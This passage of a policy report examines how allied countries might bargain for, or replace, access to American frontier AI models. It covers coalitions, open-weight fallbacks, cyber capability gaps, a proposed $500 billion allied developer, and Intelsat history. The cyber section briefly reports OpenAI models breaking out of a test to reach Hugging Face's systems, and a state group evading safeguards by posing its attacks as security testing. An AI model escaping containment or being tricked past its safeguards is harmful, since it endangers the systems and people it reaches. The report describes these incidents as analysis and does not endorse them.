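- Washington believes that its allies would really switch.

If all of these are true, the United States is better off sharing its models than losing its allies. Forethought presents the threat as one of several strategies, alongside data centres and investment. It admits that politicians today are far from considering selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, but thinks this could change as they realise what AI can do.

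It is doubtful that China would be as generous as assumed. ORF Middle East calls DeepSeek's open-weight V4 models a Chinese "counter-offer", but Leicht asks in *Import Imperatives* whether Chinese developers would keep publishing their models once other countries relied on them. Countries can also download those models today without aligning with China. A full switch would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought something more, such as Chinese chips, which are in short supply even in China.

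Some countries could threaten to supply China far more credibly than others. Taiwan can hardly threaten to supply advanced chips to a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would be strengthening a powerful neighbour. The Netherlands is further away, but ASML can't build EUV machines for China without light sources from California. If it could, the threat would be serious, because ASML's planned output already falls short of demand and machines for China would probably mean fewer for TSMC and other existing customers.

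The harm to security would be large and hard to reverse. China is already making advanced AI chips with older machines, and EUV machines would let it make better ones more cheaply. China's new partners would depend on Beijing, which also uses trade to coerce other countries. CSIS reports that after the Dutch government took control of the chip company Nexperia, China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

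American retaliation could begin long before any machine reached China. Washington could impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or refuse chip licences. It might also conclude that the partner country was no longer safe to supply. Leicht expects that firms that want access to restricted programmes like Project Glasswing will have to pass security checks, including on their ties to China. SK Telecom reportedly lost its access to Mythos over alleged ties to China. A government must prepare seriously to join China for its threat to be believed, but those preparations could lead Washington to refuse it the access it wanted to protect.

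Forethought's argument works best when a country expects the United States to shut it out permanently. Such a country has less to lose by changing alliances, so Washington has more reason to believe its threat to do so. The threat may discourage a permanent ban, but it would do little to prevent an 18-day suspension or a three-month delay in receiving a model, since no government would change alliances over those. Keeping a Chinese model on domestic hardware is a much smaller step, so Washington would more readily believe that a country would take it and would find it harder to treat as a betrayal.

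### Leicht's case for integration

Leicht would rather have partners become so useful that American companies and officials don't want to cut them off. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) contains an early version of his argument, in which countries embed themselves in a superpower's supply chains and prove they can protect its technology from theft. In *Import Imperatives*, he says America, not China, should remain the partner of choice.

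Leicht told 80,000 Hours that AI will need factories, laboratories and skilled workers as well as models. His main example is an automated robot factory in a partner country. An American model proposes a change to the production process, the factory tries it, and the model uses sensor data on the results to improve the next version. If such factories are rare, a country that has one has something the American developer needs. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen foreign takeovers now, before owners realise what their factories may be worth.

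The same logic applies to data centres. Leicht prefers contracts with developers to agreements with the US government, which can reopen a deal over an unrelated quarrel. He would ask a developer to release its commercial models in the host country's market on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington then proposed to restrict exports, the developer and its chip supplier would lobby for an exemption to protect their own investments. Leicht thinks a country that can get a gigawatt of data-centre capacity running within one to two years could probably make such a deal.

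The June order raises a problem for this theory, because Anthropic objected to it and had to obey anyway. Leicht, speaking while Fable was still switched off, called the episode a "red herring" because Americans had lost access too. But the order restricted only foreigners, and the first organisations to regain Mythos were all American. Leicht concedes that a data centre gives partners less influence over restricted models like Mythos, for which they also need to cooperate on security.

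Integration is also slow. Leicht says a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, and that he had expected to have at least another year to set up these deals. He acknowledges that if American AI pulls far ahead, the United States could do a partner much more harm by cutting it off than the partner could do in return. A robot factory designed around one American model is an example of hold-up, because its owner would struggle to run it with another.

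Leicht and Forethought disagree less than they first appear to. Both want data centres in exchange for access, and Forethought also wants middle powers to build factories and robots. Leicht accepts that, to secure the American chips it needs, a coalition trying to build its own frontier model might have to restrict chipmaking supplies or, in the extreme, hint at selling some to China. He treats this as a last resort if integration fails, whereas Forethought wants the Chinese alternative to be credible from the start. Leicht's order seems better for most allies, because a data centre or a good factory is worth having even if no dispute ever comes, while preparing to change sides has drawbacks straight away.

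### Bargaining together

A group of partners could put more pressure on the United States than any one of them could alone. guywj calls for a coalition that combines its members' leverage to win frontier access, and cites Judith Dada's outline in the Economist. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea memory chips, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

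The levers would complement each other because they work at different speeds. A power cut does damage immediately, a memory embargo within weeks or months, and a lithography embargo after a year or more. Members could also agree not to fill orders that another member had refused, so that an American firm couldn't just switch suppliers. The US government would also find it harder to isolate a single country if retaliation meant a dispute with seven countries.

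The differences that make the coalition useful also make it hard to hold together. In a short dispute, Norway might have to act first and face retaliation first, before the Dutch embargo had any effect. It would probably want compensation. The members also want different things. One government may care about early access for its cyber defenders, while another wants cheap models for its companies.

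The bigger danger is that the United States offers one member of a bloc a separate deal. In the invented example, a partner with a weak fallback gets 45 by negotiating alone. Suppose three such partners could get 60 each as a bloc, and the bloc would collapse if any of them left. The United States would have to concede 180 in total. If it instead gave one member 65 and settled with the others for 45 each, it would concede only 155. The member that left would gain 5, and the other two would lose 15 each. A small penalty for leaving wouldn't prevent this, because the United States could offer that member almost 90 and still concede less than 180 in total.

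Governments already negotiate separately. In June, Britain asked for its own exemption while Brussels held its own talks. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are still fairly content with their separate relationships with Washington and would see little reason to join a European-led project. Casteels notes that Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time.

Liu recommends small coalitions of countries that trust each other and make complementary parts of a product. A small group is easier to keep together but can withhold fewer things, and trust may be lacking between the countries it most needs. Japan and South Korea, for example, would be central to almost any chip coalition, but they are the two countries in Liu's example of a chip embargo.

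guywj regards a leverage coalition as a cheap trial before anyone spends $500 billion on a jointly built frontier model, since both would need the same political unity. It would certainly cost less. But a failed attempt could still bring retaliation, and it would show Washington which members give in first.

The MATCH Act is giving Europe a smaller trial of this kind. Under EU law, member states control their own exports but tariffs are set by the whole bloc, so the Dutch can refuse an export licence alone but need other members' help to retaliate. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, collects several supportive statements from late 2026. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and President Macron called for solidarity with any member under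 economic pressure. France's trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not "react impulsively". Using the Anti-Coercion Instrument would require a qualified majority of member states, some of which would be risking American tariffs on their own exports to protect a Dutch company's sales in China.

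## What could a country use if it lost access?

A ministry that lost access to its AI model would still have to operate the next day, whereas an embargo on chipmaking machines might take a year to hurt the United States. The ministry could turn to a second supplier, run an open-weight model on domestic computers, use a national model, or rely on a frontier developer built jointly with other countries. The costs and times below are rough estimates.

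| Fallback | Capability | Cost | Time to activate | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, by API | At or near the frontier | Normal fees, plus rewriting and retesting | Hours to weeks | The second supplier's government |
| Open-weight model on domestic compute | About three to four months behind in general, four to seven in cyber | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Perhaps hours if rehearsed; many months if the country still has to buy chips | Foreign chips and future model releases |
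| National model | Usually well behind | Single-digit millions to adapt an open model; far more to train one from scratch | Immediate if already in use; otherwise a year or more | Foreign chips, and often a foreign partner or base model |
| Allied frontier developer | Frontier, if it succeeds | About $500 billion over four years | About two years after launch, if all goes well | American chips, and the other members |

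### A second supplier

The cheapest preparation is to keep an account with another developer and write software that can switch between models. How much this helps depends on what goes wrong. Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier could raise prices or worsen its service, run short of computing power and serve other customers first, or cut the country off altogether. A second American supplier protects well against high prices but less well against a chip shortage, which could affect every developer at once.

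A second American supplier would have worked as a fallback in June 2026, because Lutnick's letter named only two Anthropic models. It would not have helped if he had sent the same letter to OpenAI and Google. Buying the same model through a second cloud company gives even less protection. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the Anthropic models through different cloud platforms all lost them at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

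They recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight model. In practice the other producer state is China. A Chinese API would still work if the United States ordered its companies to cut off access, but Beijing could interrupt it, and the ministry would be sending its documents to a Chinese company. France's Mistral is another possibility. It published the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

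An American company can protect a country against an American order to cut off access if it supplies model weights instead of a service. Amazon, for example, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model ability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a gap of around three months.

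*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so for users it is typically larger than it was on launch day. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government unwilling to use Chinese models currently gives up about three more months.

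These figures probably understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, a measured gap of four months is really closer to eight. According to the same analysis, the figures could also err in the other direction, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make them perform worse. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

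The gap seems to be larger in hacking. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese developer Z.ai in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network attacks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

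A gap of months can mean a large difference in ability if frontier models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI said its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, before the weights were public. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never made the browser run code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading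 American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before.

The closed models had their safeguards switched off for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less out of them. Kimi's overall cyber score also comes from a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimated that a newer open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber in October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened since the summer, but it gives no sign that the gap is still closing.

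### Running a model at home

A country that wants an open-weight fallback should download the weights before it needs them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing them locally, because a government can close a hosting service as easily as an API. Licences can also limit how a model is used. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model but publishes a much smaller version under a permissive licence.

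A country needs chips to run the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Their estimate of $3–5 billion in capital costs for a 100,000-chip cluster works out at $2–3 million for 64 chips, while Leicht's estimates for chips in secure data centres imply about $6 million. A group that size would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, so electricity is not the main obstacle for a small system. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic systems serving government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

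A country can't count on buying the chips after it loses access, since it might need an export licence from the government that cut it off. It also needs people who can install the model, adapt it and judge whether its answers are good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing and training cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

Finally, the government has to practise switching models. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Kimi, and the replacement has to connect to the same databases and tools. Woodward and Rogoyski want operators of security-critical systems to test the switch regularly. A ministry could go further and run some of its routine work on the domestic model every day. This would put the chips to use and expose faults early, and in an emergency the ministry could pause the less urgent work to free up chips.

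Using substitute models for routine work might save money. AISI calculates that a long test run costing about $85 with Claude Opus would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A government running the models on its own underused servers would pay more per run than these prices suggest.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this fallback depends partly on how the US government treats them. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese firms of illicitly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, @IT reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter against restrictions, which 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. OpenAI and Anthropic had been arguing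 for restrictions in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, though OpenAI signed the letter a day after it appeared.

A ban on American companies would not stop a foreign ministry from running a model it had already downloaded. But most organisations use models this large through a specialised cloud provider, even when the weights are public. If that provider is American, a ban would cut off all its customers from the fallback on the same day. Sanctions on Moonshot could also scare off the ministry's banks and contractors. The United States might even make future chip licences conditional on not running Chinese models, much as it now attaches conditions to serving Chinese customers.

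Washington can also weaken the fallback through export controls that don't mention open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. American developers have also made their models harder to distil. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones, compared with three to six months in September. This forecast could be wrong, and Chinese developers are trying to replace the lost chips with Huawei's. If it is right, the export controls that protect the American lead over China will also leave America's allies with a worse substitute.

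American open models are one alternative, and their number is growing. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models that businesses can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A careful government would keep both a Chinese and a non-Chinese model so that it could switch if either became politically unusable. Storing a second set of weights costs almost nothing compared with the chips.

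### What national programmes have achieved

Governments often hope to avoid this problem by building their own models, with modest results so far. The Sovereign AI Index, published by CNAS in April 2026, found that all fifty top-ranked foundation models came from the United States or China. About 70% of the national projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the index concludes that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

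Money alone hasn't ended this dependence. The UAE and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the investment the index could identify. The UAE has produced its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on cooperation with China. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported chips each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, has some 550,000 chips.

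Britain is an example of what a capable country can build on a moderate budget. Its public AI computing power grew about tenfold within a year of January 2025, and a group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, with release planned for late 2026. Isambard draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

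Most countries take a cheaper option and spend a few million dollars adapting an existing open-weight model to their own languages and data. This can be worthwhile. India's Sarvam models, for example, serve schools and health services in Indian languages. But an adapted model usually inherits the abilities of the model it started from, so it gives a country little more protection against losing access than the original weights do.

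Training a model from scratch gives a country more independence but leaves it further behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can afford to train a model that performs as well as last year's best. But the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027.

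Leicht worries more about the politics of national champions than about their cost. A government that has put a few hundred million into one may keep waiting for it to reach the frontier because admitting failure would be embarrassing. It may also push its own firms to use the weaker product. He would give national champions limited support and no protection from imports. But he thinks they could be useful in an emergency, and suggests that European allies might keep Mistral going as a joint fallback.

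### Leicht's $500 billion developer

A country that must have frontier AI and can't trust the United States to supply it has to help build a new frontier developer. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), published just after the June order, estimates that building one would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| What the money buys | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
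| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Existing AI companies and their teams | 25 |
| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht calculates that the project needs about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly what one major American developer has already scheduled. He says he is no expert on data centres and his numbers may be well off. They look plausible, though. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that rate, Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $200–240 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be new to the business and buying in a tight market.

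The staff bill covers only about 3,000 people. Seven founders would share $2.5 billion, and 150 senior researchers would cost another $10 billion. The project would have to pay in cash what American developers pay in shares, and compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Leicht wants people from the American laboratories because they would bring unpublished working methods. He expects it to become harder to acquire methods this way as the laboratories become more secretive.

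The $80 billion for political support is unusual in a technology budget. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes", meaning measures such as cheaper electricity for industry and payments to regions that host data centres. He fears that without it, governments would abandon the project once AI became unpopular.

Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to start the project and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Their treasuries would pay most of the cost and own the company in return, as European governments did with Airbus. A member that left early would lose its investment. The project would spend $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to have combined capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht thinks the project can manage on less because it wouldn't have billions of customers to serve. In an interview with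 Reed of 80,000 Hours, he said the bloc could afford it but that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

The plan's obvious weakness is that the chips are American. A government that restricts Fable for security reasons is unlikely to let allies buy 3 million chips to build their own Fable. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the sale because it wants more large customers, and that the coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies. That threat would leave the coalition's members with little bargaining power for anything else.

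The project would also need American coding agents at first. Leicht writes that Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to develop frontier language models. He budgets $3 billion for foreign coding agents in the first 18 months, until the project can build its own.

Even if everything went well, the project would take about two years to deploy a frontier model. A member that lost access before then would still need one of the cheaper fallbacks. Once the model was deployed, members would no longer depend on American models, but they would depend on imported chips and on one another.

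Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more optimistic. It argues that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have, have planned or could obtain, but concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. This makes a much stronger case for a joint attempt at one competitive model than for a permanent rival to the American developers.

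guywj thinks there is a good chance that AI will split into specialised models and hardware, which would make a general frontier model an expensive mistake. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen. He told Reed that probably no treasury would happily buy a share in a speculative company with no clear way to earn the money back.

A cheaper allied developer could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier, as Mistral and the Chinese laboratories do. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that this solves nothing. Countries can import the best American models as long as the United States allows it. If it restricts access, the follower can no longer study or distil those models and falls further behind. Washington would also object if the follower published its weights. 80,000 Hours quotes Leicht's argument that American companies would have only four months to sell a model before a free equivalent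 undercut them.

This reasoning doesn't account for temporary cut-offs, the only kind allies have faced so far. The June order lasted 18 days and the wait for Mythos nearly three months. A model a few months old would have kept most offices working through both. Leicht's own earlier suggestion of keeping Mistral as an emergency reserve suits such disputes well, although relying on models behind the frontier is a poor response to permanent exclusion.

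### Does a country need the frontier at all?

For many uses, a country that lost access could probably turn to open-weight models. RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for the job, and takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard. @IT reports that RedMonk thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. An office that was happy with its AI last winter could therefore run something similar on its own computers today.

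In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute shares their view that a country loses more by using AI badly than by not owning it. But Leicht and Ball's advice still assumes that somebody will supply the frontier AI to adapt.

The argument for needing frontier AI is about competition. Leicht points to financial trading, where firms spend heavily to gain microseconds, and expects AI to make other markets more like that. If a rival's model is slightly better, a firm could lose the whole contract. But in his interview with Reed, he also says that a company that discovers a new material a few months early gains little if everyone needs 24 months to start production. The lead would matter more if factories were automated and each improvement helped the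 company find the next one sooner.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how fast the physical economy will move, which nobody knows, and partly on whether other people's AI makes a country's own AI less useful. A model that translates letters or summarises medical notes works equally well whatever a neighbouring country uses. For work like this, a three-month-old version is fine and an 18-day outage is a much bigger problem than a lower benchmark score, so a country should spend on reliability first.

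Losing access could affect some public services more than expected, because how capable a model they need depends on the models other people use. Leicht warns that AI could flood governments with legal challenges, regulatory filings and synthetic media. If fraudsters use the newest model to fabricate documents, a benefits office may not be able to detect them with an older one.

### Cyber defence and military use

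How good a country's cyber defence must be always depends partly on its opponents, but much of the work doesn't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples include sorting through security logs, deciding which updates to install first and reviewing code. They say a model that trails the frontier provides a basic level of capability, not parity. Because most successful attacks still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and unpatched software, a poor country would usually gain more from fixing these than from buying better AI.

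Open-weight models have made basic security measures more urgent, because criminals can download the models too. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A defender could use the same model to do the same analysis, but sending out updates faster is a better remedy and requires no AI.

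An open-weight fallback gives a defender tools comparable to those of an attacker who relies on open models, but a hostile state may have better ones. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by passing the work off as a security test. By Anthropic's account, which nobody has independently verified, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and a few of the attacks succeeded. An export order would cut off an allied security agency that uses its real name, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a group like this, which can use false accounts. The agency could then be relying on a model six months older than the frontier model its attackers use.

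One case suggests that this position isn't hopeless, because a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards block the task. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that the company fended off the attack with real effort.

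Hugging Face also has many AI engineers, unlike most organisations. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A national fallback for cyber defence would therefore need a team able to use it on behalf of hospitals and power companies.

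Frontier access matters most for finding and fixing unknown flaws before an enemy uses them. The joint test of Kimi K3 measured a slightly different skill, exploiting known flaws, but its result of 0 out of 41 against 20 suggests how much a defender without frontier access could miss. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities. A country that loses access loses that time, but can recover some of it if an ally with access shares what it finds.

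Military use varies in the same way. An army can plan deliveries of spare parts with an older model, as long as the model keeps working. Being six months behind could lead to more deaths in jobs where the army's AI competes directly with an enemy's, such as attacking and defending networks or controlling drones. However, it is uncertain how much the model matters compared with weapons and training.

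Armed forces also have to consider that a cut-off may come just when they need the models, since Washington might withdraw them if it disapproved of an ally's military operation. Leicht recommends secure national data centres for military work, with contracts that let developers' models run inside them, though access would still depend on the supplier keeping its promise. The United States is already reducing its own reliance on single suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing American national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

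## What did earlier technology-sharing arrangements show?

Since the 1940s, the United States has controlled technologies that its allies relied on, including nuclear weapons research, communications satellites, reactor fuel and satellite navigation. If bargaining theory is right, the United States should have offered better terms when its allies' alternatives improved. In most of these cases it did, but it usually had another reason to do so, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik. These cases are also well known partly because the allies eventually built their own alternatives, so they are a poor guide to how often countries try to do so and fail.

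### Intelsat's first terms

In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites, and no other Western country could launch one. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to build a worldwide system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up the organisation later called Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites and owned them jointly, while COMSAT managed them.

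The Europeans had a poor alternative. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was not good enough. They did have undersea telephone cables, with plans to expand them greatly by 1966. The US government weakened that option by pressing AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to cables wherever either would do.

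The Europeans had some leverage of their own. The United States needed ground stations on their territory, and it needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. European governments also negotiated as a bloc. To offset this, the United States insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks.

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Forethought gives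 the starting share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but the 60.1% is probably a slip, because the American share could then have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

COMSAT, the American member and the largest, could carry ordinary decisions with its own votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points together, so even with their support the Americans needed another 4 from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each supply alone. The Europeans could therefore block a decision that the other four members wanted only if Britain, France and West Germany all withheld their votes.

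The European members could not always block the United States for long. For some decisions about getting the first global system running, the votes the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 after 60 days. It could then go ahead with the support of its three non-European allies, even if every European member objected. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously in practice. The Americans may have listened to the Europeans, or the Europeans may have gone along because they knew how a vote would end.

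The Intelsat agreement also restricted members' access to technology and its use. Members could use inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat. The rule did not cover data on launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit. A European company could therefore use the data to become a better supplier to Intelsat, but had no right to use it to build a rival system.

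### The promised renegotiation

The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The members would try to bring new terms into force by January 1970. However, the treaty set no penalty for missing that date, and the interim terms would continue until new ones replaced them, so the United States lost nothing by delaying. The conference opened on schedule, but the permanent terms did not come into force until February 1973.

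These terms, in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), reduced American control in several ways:

- No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board, however much it used the system. The other governors shared any excess equally.
- Intelsat got its own management, with up to six years for the change. COMSAT stayed on as manager until 1979.
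- Members could set up separate satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, whose findings would only be recommendations.

The United States also lost its absolute veto. An important decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could block the first route alone with its 40% of the votes, but to block the second it needed three other governors on its side, on a board of about twenty.

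Europe got better terms before it had a better alternative. When the delegates agreed the text in May 1971, Europe had no communications satellite in orbit and no rocket that could put one there. Its latest rocket, Europa II, failed six months later.

The prospect of an alternative to Intelsat may have been enough to influence the United States. American officials were evidently worried about a rival several years before anyone could build one. In 1966 NASA's administrator, James Webb, warned that the Europeans would be able to launch a working communications satellite once they finished their launch site in French Guiana. According to another NASA paper, Intelsat's health depended partly on its main members feeling that they were partners and not "puppets".

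The United States expected from the beginning to give up some control of Intelsat. According to Forethought, everyone in 1964 thought the American lead would shrink, and the American negotiators accepted less influence later in exchange for more at first. They cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, because these would suit poorer countries and the American armed forces. Intelsat had built that system by the time the other members gained votes.

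The wider membership also mattered. Intelsat had 77 members by the early 1970s, amendments at the final conference needed a two-thirds majority, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change was due to Europe's prospects.

Members found it harder to change who benefited from the spending. In 1971 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending. American companies had a head start, and the treaty favoured suppliers from other member countries only when their price and quality were comparable. *Satellite communications*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, criticises the years to 1971 more broadly as "pre-emptive underdevelopment", in which satellites were introduced hurriedly but under tight constraints on how the technology could develop.

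### Symphonie and Ariane

A country that wanted its own satellite needed a rocket to launch it, and the United States controlled the available ones. In 1965 the US government adopted a policy of refusing help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellites outside Intelsat. It relaxed the wording in 1967, the year France and West Germany merged their national projects into a joint project called Symphonie. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* traces the partnership to the two countries' 1963 Élysée treaty.

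In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA to launch two satellites. NASA agreed to launch them for a fee if they were experimental, and said any later use would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial system and decided to use Europe's own rocket, though it was more expensive and less likely to work.

The American position then moved back and forth. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch a European system as long as Intelsat did not find against it. The Europeans took this to mean they needed only a little over a third of the votes. Four months later the department said two-thirds would have to vote in favour. COMSAT and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the stricter requirement. A later letter, reprinted in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, acknowledged that launchers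 were the European governments' greatest concern. The United States also objected to the area the Europeans wanted to serve, which included North Africa and much of the Middle East.

After Europa II failed, the two Symphonie satellites had no rocket. The Soviet Union said it could not launch them before 1976, so in June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms, including the restriction to experimental use. The satellites were launched in December 1974 and August 1975.

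European governments had already decided in July 1973 to build the Ariane rocket. Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency, said that Symphonie helped bring about that decision, which "avoided having to rely on others" for launches, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. André Lebeau, another former head of the agency, argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two launches without conditions.

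Both men had reason to see Ariane as a reply to the Americans, and the 1974 contract cannot have caused the 1973 decision to build it. The American conditions of 1968 to 1972 could have, and they clearly helped the French argue their case. But France had wanted an independent launcher for years and was developing its own missiles. The other large countries wanted something in return for their support. West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain got a maritime satellite. Without those bargains, the American conditions might well have led to more complaints but no launcher.

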